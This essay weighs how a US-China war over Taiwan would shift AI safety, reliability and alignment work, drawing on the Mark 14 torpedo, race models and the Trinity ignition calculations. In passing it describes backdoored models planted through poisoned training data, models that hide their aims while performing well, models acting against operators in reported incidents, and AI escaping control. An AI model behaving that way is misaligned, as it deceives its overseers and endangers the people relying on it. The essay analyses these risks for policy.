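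Security and alignment sometimes require the same tests. Suppose Chinese agents tampered with an American model's training data so that it behaved normally until a prompt contained a certain phrase, then gave false coordinates. A model that had developed a similar hidden tendency by accident would look much the same from outside, and a method that exposed one might expose the other. The Washington research organization CNAS (2026) discusses the two dangers together, arguing that once AI is capable enough for military use, the limit will be how far it is trusted.

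Reliability and alignment can also conflict. For example, a model that plans supply flights might obey every order in 10,000 exercises, leading its commanders to conclude that it is dependable and let it act without approval. But if the exercises never included a week without contact with headquarters or an order to hand over to a replacement, nobody would know what the model would do in those situations. Its engineers may also have trained it to stop querying odd orders because the queries slowed the exercises. The model would then have more power and give fewer warnings, while its record looked better.

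### The case for redirection

According to the argument that war would redirect safety work, unreliable weapons hurt the people who use them, so armed forces want assurance that their weapons work, and war therefore brings money for safety.

There is good evidence that unreliable weapons hurt their users. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former navy pilot, said of language models in weapons, "You're going to kill your own troops" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

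Armed forces also want assurance that their systems are reliable. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues that "militaries want their systems to work" and to keep full control of them. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Some services already pursue reliability routinely. The US Navy's submarine force has a very low accident rate, which Paul Scharre of CNAS attributes to strict procedures.

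The last step is the weakest because an organization can want reliable weapons but still not pay for the tests, or not believe the results.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious defects. The navy took 21 months after Pearl Harbor to find and fix them all, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011).

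The navy had tested the torpedo often, but not realistically. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, so crews fired recoverable practice torpedoes, which had a buoyant head instead of an explosive one and ran under the target ship. Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the navy never fired a production model at an actual target before the war.

The torpedo also had a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the charge beneath a ship's keel. It sank an old submarine in a trial in May 1926. According to *Torpedoes*, a chapter in a history of the navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the bureau never ran another destructive test of the exploder before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which failed.

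| Defect | Why peacetime tests missed it | When the navy acted |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | The depth recorder was in a place where it made the same error as the depth control | August 1, 1942, when the bureau told the fleet |
| The magnetic exploder often went off early | Most tests took place in the same magnetic latitude | June or July 1943, when the Pacific Fleet switched it off |
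| The contact exploder jammed on direct hits | The navy had increased the torpedo's speed without adequately retesting the firing pin | September 1943, when the navy fixed it |

Each defect hid the next. While torpedoes ran far below ships, the fleet could not tell that their magnetic exploders were too sensitive, and it learned the full number of duds only after switching those exploders off.

The navy was also slow to believe its own crews. On December 24, 1941, the submarine *Sargo* fired at four targets and missed with every torpedo. The bureau blamed captains for such failures, and the navy removed some captains from command. In June 1942 Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had crews fire torpedoes through nets, which proved that the torpedoes ran too deep. Cox writes that Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes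 by then.

Submariners thought that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau estimated no more than 2%. When captains asked permission to switch off the magnetic exploder, their superiors refused. Many captains did it anyway once they were out of sight of land, according to NavWeaps, a naval reference site. Some exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes, which made the official records less reliable. In mid-1943 a fleet report listed only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots.

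On July 24, 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a large Japanese tanker and then hit it with one dud torpedo after another. The submarine's captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor as evidence. Crews there fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped warheads onto steel plates, and confirmed that a direct hit could jam the firing pin.

The Mark 14 torpedo gives the redirection argument some support. Combat exposed faults that 15 years of peacetime testing had missed, and by January 1944 American torpedoes were mostly reliable. Admiral William Blandy, the head of the bureau, ordered that no torpedo device become standard until the navy had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle. The war therefore led to a stricter testing rule, but only after submariners had risked their lives for more than a year with a weapon that often failed.

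The navy took longer to admit that its torpedoes were defective than to fix them. A crew could switch off the magnetic exploder at sea, but the navy took almost eight months after Pearl Harbor to admit the first defect, and a six-week war would have ended long before that. Developers can update software much faster than a navy can rebuild torpedoes, but faster updates would not shorten a similar delay in admitting a defect.

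AI testing can fail the way the depth recorder did, because developers often use one model to grade another. If both models have the same flaw, the grades may not reveal it. Secrecy could also hide faults. The bureau hid the magnetic exploder from the fleet until 1941, so the people most likely to notice its faults never used it in peacetime. A developer that excluded outside testers to protect its model weights would risk missing faults for the same reason.

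### Failures that battle would not reveal

The torpedo's faults were also unusually easy to find, because they were common and interfered with its main task. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 92% chance of not appearing in 800 uses. A captain could also see that a tanker was still afloat. But a model with hidden aims might do its assigned work well for months, and commanders would see only the good results.

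Military tests usually measure how well a system does a known job. They can show whether a model plans supply flights correctly, but they are less likely to show how it behaves in situations the testers didn't anticipate. More combat experience would help much more with testing known jobs than with finding out how a model behaves in those situations.

The Pentagon's current incentives do not consistently favour reliability. In the January 2026 memo that ranked slow adoption as a worse risk than "imperfect alignment", the Department of War also ordered monthly reports on how fast its main AI projects deploy, and tied future funding mainly to a system's usage and its effect on missions. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, object that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. Their objection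 goes a little too far, because measuring mission impact should catch some failures, but staff can count users in a week, and measuring performance reliably takes much longer. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026), a defence market analysis, also finds that the Pentagon increasingly puts access to AI ahead of its traditional concern with reliability.

### Who decides what is safe enough

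Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, doubt that military competition improves safety at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that claims of an arms race with China have lowered the level of safety that people accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West base their argument on how engineers have judged dangerous technology since the Cold War. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then test whether a particular system in a particular use stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. No government has set a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have set their own limits instead and rely on general capability tests, which cannot show that a model is fit for a specific military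 job. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type.

The difference affects how many tests are enough. One engineering standard grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed, and its strictest level allows at most one failure in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim to meet that level, while 3,000 would support only the next level down. The trials would also have to resemble the actual job, so ordinary chatbot conversations would be little evidence of how reliably a model chooses targets.

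This is a strong criticism of using general tests to approve military systems. The claim about arms races is harder to prove. Hegseth's memo, which came out after the paper, fits it well, since he justified accepting more risk by calling military AI a race. But Starr developed his limits during the nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not have to lower standards. (His limit applied to civilian power stations, which no general was waiting to use in battle.)

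Khlaaf and Myers West also treat much alignment work as speculation that distracts from real engineering. Events in 2026 have weakened that part of their case. In the Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, the models acted on their surroundings in ways their operators did not want, which an engineer could reasonably call a hazard in the traditional sense.

### What military incentives can and cannot do

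Horowitz thinks armed forces have strong reasons to be more cautious than these critics expect. Many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will act against their own interests, for example by handing nuclear warning entirely to a machine they cannot validate.

But he also describes a cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and only later about the right amount. Commanders would be least inclined to ask for tests if a war began during the first stage. He adds that a country is more likely to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces if it doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. By analogy, whichever side thought it was losing over Taiwan would be the most tempted to use a model it did not fully trust. His reassurance is also limited to nuclear weapons and AI built for specific tasks. An officer would probably check a general-purpose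 planning assistant much less carefully than a missile warning system.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes strong institutional pressure to make military equipment robust, but also a high tolerance for accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in non-combat accidents between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces. While developing the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem because the programme was behind schedule. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Pentagon skipped those tests in peacetime, and Scharre expects the temptation to skip tests to be worse in a war.

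Scharre (2026) wrote that the Pentagon was right to focus on speed but that its methods for assuring AI would "need to catch up". Some officers seem to agree, judging by the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The people who will fight with a system have the best reason to want it tested, but they do not always control the schedule or the budget.

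### What the Pentagon is paying for

The Pentagon's record suggests that fear of bad weapons does not reliably lead armed forces to spend on testing AI. Scharre reports that in 2019 the research organization RAND found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe and performed well. By 2026 Congress had ordered improvements, but many parts of a strong testing system were still missing.

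The most detailed recent account is *The AI Acquisition Nexus* by Sean Courtney (2026), a navy engineering officer. According to Courtney, the 2026 defense act requires an assessment of major AI systems and also requires the Pentagon to write an AI security policy, set security standards and build sandboxes, isolated environments in which staff can try out AI. The policy must cover stolen models, tampering, leaked data, jailbreaks, compromised suppliers and hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Courtney's list of threats does not include a model with aims of its own. The act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, which might consider that threat.

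A 2024 Pentagon manual also addresses reliability by requiring government testers to use data that the contractor did not train on, which would prevent a mistake like the one with the navy's faulty depth recorder. But the army, navy and air force each decide how much evidence is enough. If the air force certified a model that predicts engine faults, the navy would not even have to read the results before testing a similar model for ships. Courtney proposes a shared certificate and wants operational tests to include attacks on the model. A shared certificate would save time without skipping any test that had not already been done, so a hurried wartime department should welcome it.

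The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the Pentagon lacks standard, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. The Carnegie Endowment urges the Pentagon to invest in red-teaming and testing facilities and to set clear minimum requirements. These recommendations show what is missing more than what the Pentagon funds.

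Public evidence about spending is thin and mixed. Congress has ordered more security work, while the Pentagon has halved the staff of its operational test office. The war with Iran has not settled the matter. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help choose priorities and plan strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This use of AI should have produced much information about reliability, but the Pentagon has not published how often the tools were wrong.

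### What would probably grow or shrink

The table ranks the four kinds of work from most to least protected. The entries are judgements based on the incentives and cases above, and compare each kind of work with its level just before the crisis.

| Kind of work | Blockade | War of a few weeks | War of a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Reliability | Grows slowly | Shrinks | Grows |
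| Misuse prevention | Holds | Holds for the public, shrinks for military users | Grows for cyberattacks, shrinks for slow biology studies |
| Alignment | Holds | Shrinks | Holds where it also detects sabotage, shrinks elsewhere |

Security would come first because the threat would be obvious from the first day, and the developer, the armed forces and the government would all want protection from it. Some security work could also be finished even in a short war, since a company can restrict access to its model weights or isolate a network within days.

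Reliability depends more on the length of the war. In a blockade, testers would have time but no information from combat, much like the navy in the 1930s, so they might become confident in unrealistic tests. In a short war, they would get that information but have little time to use it, and commanders would put models to new uses with only brief checks. Only a long war would provide both, so reliability work would probably grow most there. Even then, the first year could go badly, as it did with the Mark 14 torpedo.

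Safeguards against misuse would hold up fairly well in models available to the public, because removing existing filters would do little for the war effort. A government that feared Chinese hackers would want stricter limits on who could use a model for cyberattacks. It would have less reason to pay for slow biology studies, and its own forces would ask for models that refuse fewer requests.

Alignment research would be the safety work least likely to keep its support during a war, because its benefits are the hardest for a commander to see. Studying a model's long-term aims would rarely help win an imminent battle, and the people able to do it could be making models more useful instead. Monitoring models is more likely to keep support because it can also catch enemy sabotage, but it uses chips, which a war over Taiwan would make scarce.

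A visible accident could change this order of priorities. If an American model attacked a friendly network in the first months of a long war, commanders would have evidence as hard to dismiss as the *Tinosa*'s last torpedo, and they might demand alignment work themselves.

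## Whether accepting more accident risk to win a war is rational

Governments at war accept risks they would refuse in peacetime. They send soldiers into battle and fly aircraft that are due for repair, and few people call this irrational if it helps to win. A government might therefore reasonably accept a higher chance of an AI accident to get a useful model sooner. Whether it should do so depends on how much the model would help, how bad an accident could be, and whose losses the government counts.

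### The rule and its numbers

Relaxing safety testing is rational only if the added chance of winning, multiplied by the loss from defeat, exceeds the added chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would cause. A catastrophe here means an accident that devastates much of the world, for example because nobody can regain control of a model.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early would raise the chance of victory by 5 percentage points, and that a catastrophe would be 100 times worse than defeat. The early release would then justify at most 0.05 percentage points (5 ÷ 100) of added accident risk, or 1 chance in 2,000.

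| Gain in the chance of victory | Catastrophe compared with defeat | Most added accident risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Equally bad | 5 points (1 in 20) |
| 5 points | 10 times worse | 0.5 points (1 in 200) |
| 5 points | 100 times worse | 0.05 points (1 in 2,000) |
| 5 points | 10,000 times worse | 0.0005 points (1 in 200,000) |
| 20 points | 100 times worse | 0.2 points (1 in 500) |
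| 1 point | 100 times worse | 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) |

Reasonable people might disagree by a factor of 20 about how much an early release would raise the chance of winning, but they could easily disagree by a factor of thousands about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat. Five percentage points is probably a high estimate of the gain from a single early release, since the armed forces would usually have a fully tested model only a few months older.

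Nobody could measure the accident risk precisely enough to apply the decision rule exactly. Showing that something happens less than once in 2,000 trials takes about 6,000 trials without an occurrence (the 3/n rule), and each trial here is an entire wartime release, not one session with a model. But the decision rule can still exclude some choices. An official who thinks that skipping a set of tests adds a percentage point of accident risk cannot justify it by a 5-point gain in the chance of winning, unless a catastrophe would be at most five times as bad as defeat.

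### When the rival relaxes too

The 5-point gain assumes that China keeps testing as before. Suppose that either country can relax testing, that each relaxation adds 0.04 points of accident risk, and that an accident harms both countries equally. If both relax testing, neither gains an advantage, but both face the combined risk. The table shows the result for the United States, on a scale where −100 is as bad as certain defeat.

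| | China keeps its tests | China relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps its tests** | 0 | −9 |
| **US relaxes** | +1 | −8 |

The United States and China each score one point more by relaxing their safety tests, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both relax their tests and score −8, although both would have scored 0 by keeping them.

A government should estimate the advantage it would still have after its rival responds. In a war of a year or more, China would have time to respond to an American decision to relax safety testing, so much of the gain would probably disappear. In a six-week war, China might not have time to respond, but the United States would also have little time to use the new model.

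### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of rivalry mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

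A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Compared with winning, defeat is worse by e and a disaster is worse by 1, so a team that considers a disaster 100 times worse than defeat has an enmity of 0.01.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing only its own. With n teams, and s never above 1, it depends on what they know:

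- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
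|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0% | 34% | 1% |

The percentages are high because, in the model, a winning team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too.

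Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. When enmity is at its maximum, making capabilities public is at least as dangerous as keeping them private. Secrecy can be more dangerous when enmity is low, because a team of modest capability that became more careful might only let a weaker, more reckless team win.

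A war over Taiwan would raise enmity and lead both sides to hide their capabilities. This secrecy might help less than it does in the model, where teams treat a rival's hidden capabilities as unknown. Wartime officials would be more likely to ask for an intelligence estimate and act on it.

### How later models change the answer

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a probability of winning that depends on how decisive a lead is. In its formula, a state ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness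 is high, above about 6 in the paper's main example.

In another version of the race, the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the whole burden of its own caution while its rival shares the benefit. With maximum enmity, equal responsibility for the risk and no information, safety can fall by half. This version fits a war better than the original, since both countries would be using their AI models at once.

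Most military uses of AI would probably do little to decide who won a war over Taiwan. Ships, missiles and geography would matter a great deal, and a slightly better planning assistant would seldom determine the outcome. Cyberattacks might be an exception, because the first side to find a flaw in a widely used system could do lasting damage.

Trager also worked on *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which examines when a state will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. A lagging state usually waits if it is far behind the leader or only moderately hostile. If it is very hostile and close behind, it will cut corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. *The IAEA Solution* offers a possible remedy, in which the leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Two countries at war would be unlikely to start such an exchange, so they would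 need to arrange it beforehand.

Whether restraint can last depends on what each side expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In its illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should therefore hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same (10 is better than 2), but race if it expects its rival to race (1 is better than 0). War destroys much of the trust that restraint requires and makes inspections very difficult.

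Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that cares only about its own survival could rationally risk human extinction. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, leading to either Chinese domination or loss of control. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build it. But if the 20% is entirely a risk of domination, and the government considers extinction from loss of control more than twice as bad as domination, the same reasoning favours holding back.

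Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for the possibility that catastrophe is much worse than defeat. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. If governments believe a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each country's own interest. In some cases, though, the leading country pauses while the lagging one races because it sees a chance to overtake.

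Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that once a race is under way, even the risk of an enormous disaster does not deter countries from going first. A catastrophe hurts every country, whoever causes it, so the harm counts equally against going first and against waiting.

The disagreement depends on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. If the rival will certainly create the same danger, a country adds no risk by relaxing its own testing, and the decision rule allows it to do so for any gain. But, as with the marginal-risk argument, a second risky model normally adds to the danger. Tan's result would apply to a war over Taiwan only if the first model released decided the outcome, which is hard to believe of a model that plans supply routes or looks for software flaws.

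### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's physicists faced a similar question and had far better tools for answering it. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could start a nuclear chain reaction in the air's nitrogen. If so, the first test would end life on Earth. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory.

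The best-known calculation dates from August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region would have to gain more energy than it lost. They deliberately chose the most pessimistic assumptions about how readily the nuclei react, and the losses still always exceeded the gains.

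The safety margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but existing bombs could not heat enough air to those temperatures. The report's summary, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, gives the required bomb volume as more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even with such a bomb, the hot electrons would lose further energy to light through Compton scattering.

The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but it is unclear whether they used the same reasoning before Trinity. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. A 1979 study settled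 the matter by showing that the oceans could ignite only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb had a yield of 20 million megatons.

Compton is famous for having set a limit on this risk. According to Nautilus, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Both figures come from one interview, 14 years after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Scientific American it had never occurred to him that the test would set the air on fire. If the physicists thought ignition was impossible, it is hard to see how they could have calculated odds of three in a million.

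The reported limit still illustrates how strict a wartime threshold could be. If Compton had expected the bomb to raise the chance of victory by 5 percentage points, a limit of three in a million would have meant treating the end of the world as about 17,000 times worse than defeat. But Germany had surrendered ten weeks before Trinity, and Japan was close to defeat. The bomb could therefore add less to the chance of victory, yet nobody is known to have lowered the limit in response.

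Some scientists thought no risk of catastrophe was acceptable. Before an underwater bomb test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak to an outsider. He worried less about the sea exploding than about the public turning against science if it learned how flimsy the evidence for safety was. An AI company that secretly skipped tests would risk its reputation in the same way.

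### A Compton constant for AI

Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) describes a similar number for AI, proposed by Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their "Compton constant" is the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, and they recommend calculating it before building one. Tegmark said his own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

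This estimate concerns a future system far more capable than the models a government would probably rush into a war over Taiwan. It also depends much more on assumptions than the 1946 calculation did. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still find that air cools too fast to burn, but nobody knows of a comparable law that limits what an AI model will do.

A Compton constant could still improve wartime decisions. A company that had published an estimate and a limit in peacetime would have to explain any change to either. Estimates from several companies would also show how much they disagreed. But a precise-looking number would make a guess seem like a measurement, and a government that wanted the model could ask for a lower guess.

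### Moral arguments for and against

The expected-value rule treats all losses as comparable, but some people think a sufficiently terrible threat changes what is permissible. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a "supreme emergency" can justify breaking even the rule against attacking civilians. The danger must be imminent, and the threatened defeat must be horrifying, not just damaging. He thought Britain faced such an emergency when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany, but not after it gained powerful allies. If leaders in a supreme emergency may deliberately kill innocent people, surely they may expose people to a small chance of an accident.

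The United States would find it hard to claim a supreme emergency over Taiwan. Losing the island would be a severe defeat, but the country would survive with its government and nuclear weapons. Taiwan could make the claim more plausibly, since its 23 million people could lose their political community. But Walzer allowed the exception to save a community from destruction, and a catastrophic AI accident could destroy that community along with many others, so the exception gives no reason to ignore the size of the accident risk.

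People in neutral countries have a different complaint. A farmer in Brazil would gain little from an American or Chinese victory but could die in an AI catastrophe, and nobody would ask for his or her consent. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If a catastrophe is 100 times worse than defeat when the US government counts only American losses, it is about 2,500 times worse when the government counts everyone's. A 5-point gain in the chance of winning would then justify an added catastrophe risk of at most 1 in 50,000, instead of 1 in 2,000.

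A defender of relaxation could answer that countries already impose risks on each other by keeping nuclear weapons, and that neutral countries would benefit if defeating an invasion deterred others. Both points have some force. But while the benefit to neutral countries is a reason to count defeat as worse, the harm an accident would do to their people should still be counted.

Even a lost war normally leaves survivors who can rebuild, while human extinction would prevent every later life. Anyone who gives those future lives much weight will consider extinction thousands or millions of times worse than defeat, and will accept almost no risk of it. Taken literally, that standard would forbid many ordinary decisions, including releasing a frontier model in peacetime, if they carried any chance of extinction. It is more reasonable to treat future lives as a reason for a very strict limit on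 the risk than as a reason to demand certainty.

The best case for accepting more accident risk is that defeat could itself be catastrophic. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others forever, the losers might never regain their freedom. Defeat would then be about as bad as a catastrophic accident, and a 5-point gain in the chance of winning could justify 5 points of accident risk.

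In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning an AI race would allow such complete domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. A country that kept its nuclear weapons would be hard to dominate.

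Katzke and Futerman's reply is probably stronger. An AI that could overpower every army on Earth would be just as dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to build it would leave little time to develop safeguards. Anyone who argues that such power would make defeat worse must therefore accept that it would also make an accident worse, and probably more likely. The argument that defeat would be catastrophic also hardly applies to most models a government might want early. For example, a tool that finds flaws in Chinese software could be very useful without giving either country global dominance.

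### A state, a leader and a company

A state's interests include those of citizens who would live on after a defeat, but a leader's interests can be much narrower. A leader who expects defeat to end in prison or death loses about as much from defeat as from a catastrophe. For that leader, a 5-point gain in the chance of winning could justify 5 points of accident risk, 100 times as much as in the original example. Political scientists call it "gambling for resurrection" when a losing leader takes a bad bet because only an unlikely success can save them.

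Both governments could be tempted to accept more accident risk to win the war. Xi Jinping might fear losing power if an invasion failed. An American president would more likely fear losing an election, which is a much weaker reason to take that risk. Generals and advisers who expected to survive a defeat might resist the decision if they learned of it in time.

A company's incentives in a war differ from its country's, because the company stands to gain or lose contracts, reputation and the government's goodwill, and it cannot lose more money than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion considers releasing a model that could cause $20 trillion of damage. It would bear at most a twentieth of the loss, so it could profit from taking up to 20 times as much risk as would be worthwhile if it had to pay for all the damage. Its executives would also suffer in a catastrophe, which should make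 them more careful than this calculation implies.

Tan proposes making companies that release unsafe systems liable for up to twice what a catastrophe would cost one competitor. No company could pay such a sum after a global disaster, but Tan argues that the prospect of liability would still deter unsafe releases. In a war, a government promise to reimburse the developer would weaken that deterrent.

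None of these parties has an obvious right to choose the acceptable risk for everyone. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should work out how large a risk is and leave elected officials and the public to decide whether to accept it. If the catastrophe in the worked example killed everyone, a 1 in 2,000 chance of it would amount to 500 expected deaths per million people, five times Starr's yearly maximum for nuclear power.

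### Misjudging the enemy

Even a well-meaning government can apply the rule badly if its estimates are wrong. Suppose officials expect an early release to add 5 percentage points to the chance of victory and 0.04 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is 100 times worse than defeat, the release scores +1. If the true figures are 1 and 0.2, it scores −19. War makes officials likely to overestimate the benefit and underestimate the risk, because the people who most want the model would often supply both estimates and few people want to seem complacent about an enemy.

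The clearest example is the Allied fear of a German atomic bomb, which drove much of the early American effort even though Germany never came close to building one. In late 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found documents showing how little progress the Germans had made. Albert Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to act in 1939. In a 1947 Newsweek article quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, he said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

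The Allies' fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first was reasonable initially, since Germany had excellent physicists and the Allies knew little about their work. It is harder to explain why learning that Germany had given up changed so little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing the news, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the Allies still had Japan to defeat, and the project had a huge workforce and a nearly finished weapon.

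The overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s followed a similar pattern, as Emery-Xu and colleagues show. By 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. It kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the United States did before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. So a government cannot assume that every alarming report is exaggerated.

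AI would be even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Both sides could therefore enter a war believing they were ahead, or rush their models out believing they were behind. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, which fits the signs of caution among Chinese officials and military writers. A wartime estimate might overlook that evidence, especially if analysts studied only what Chinese models could do.

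A government could reduce these errors by having one team estimate the military gain and another estimate the accident risk, with neither seeing the other's findings. It could also, as a developer could, tie each decision to relax testing to a specific belief about the rival, and restore the tests if that belief proved wrong.
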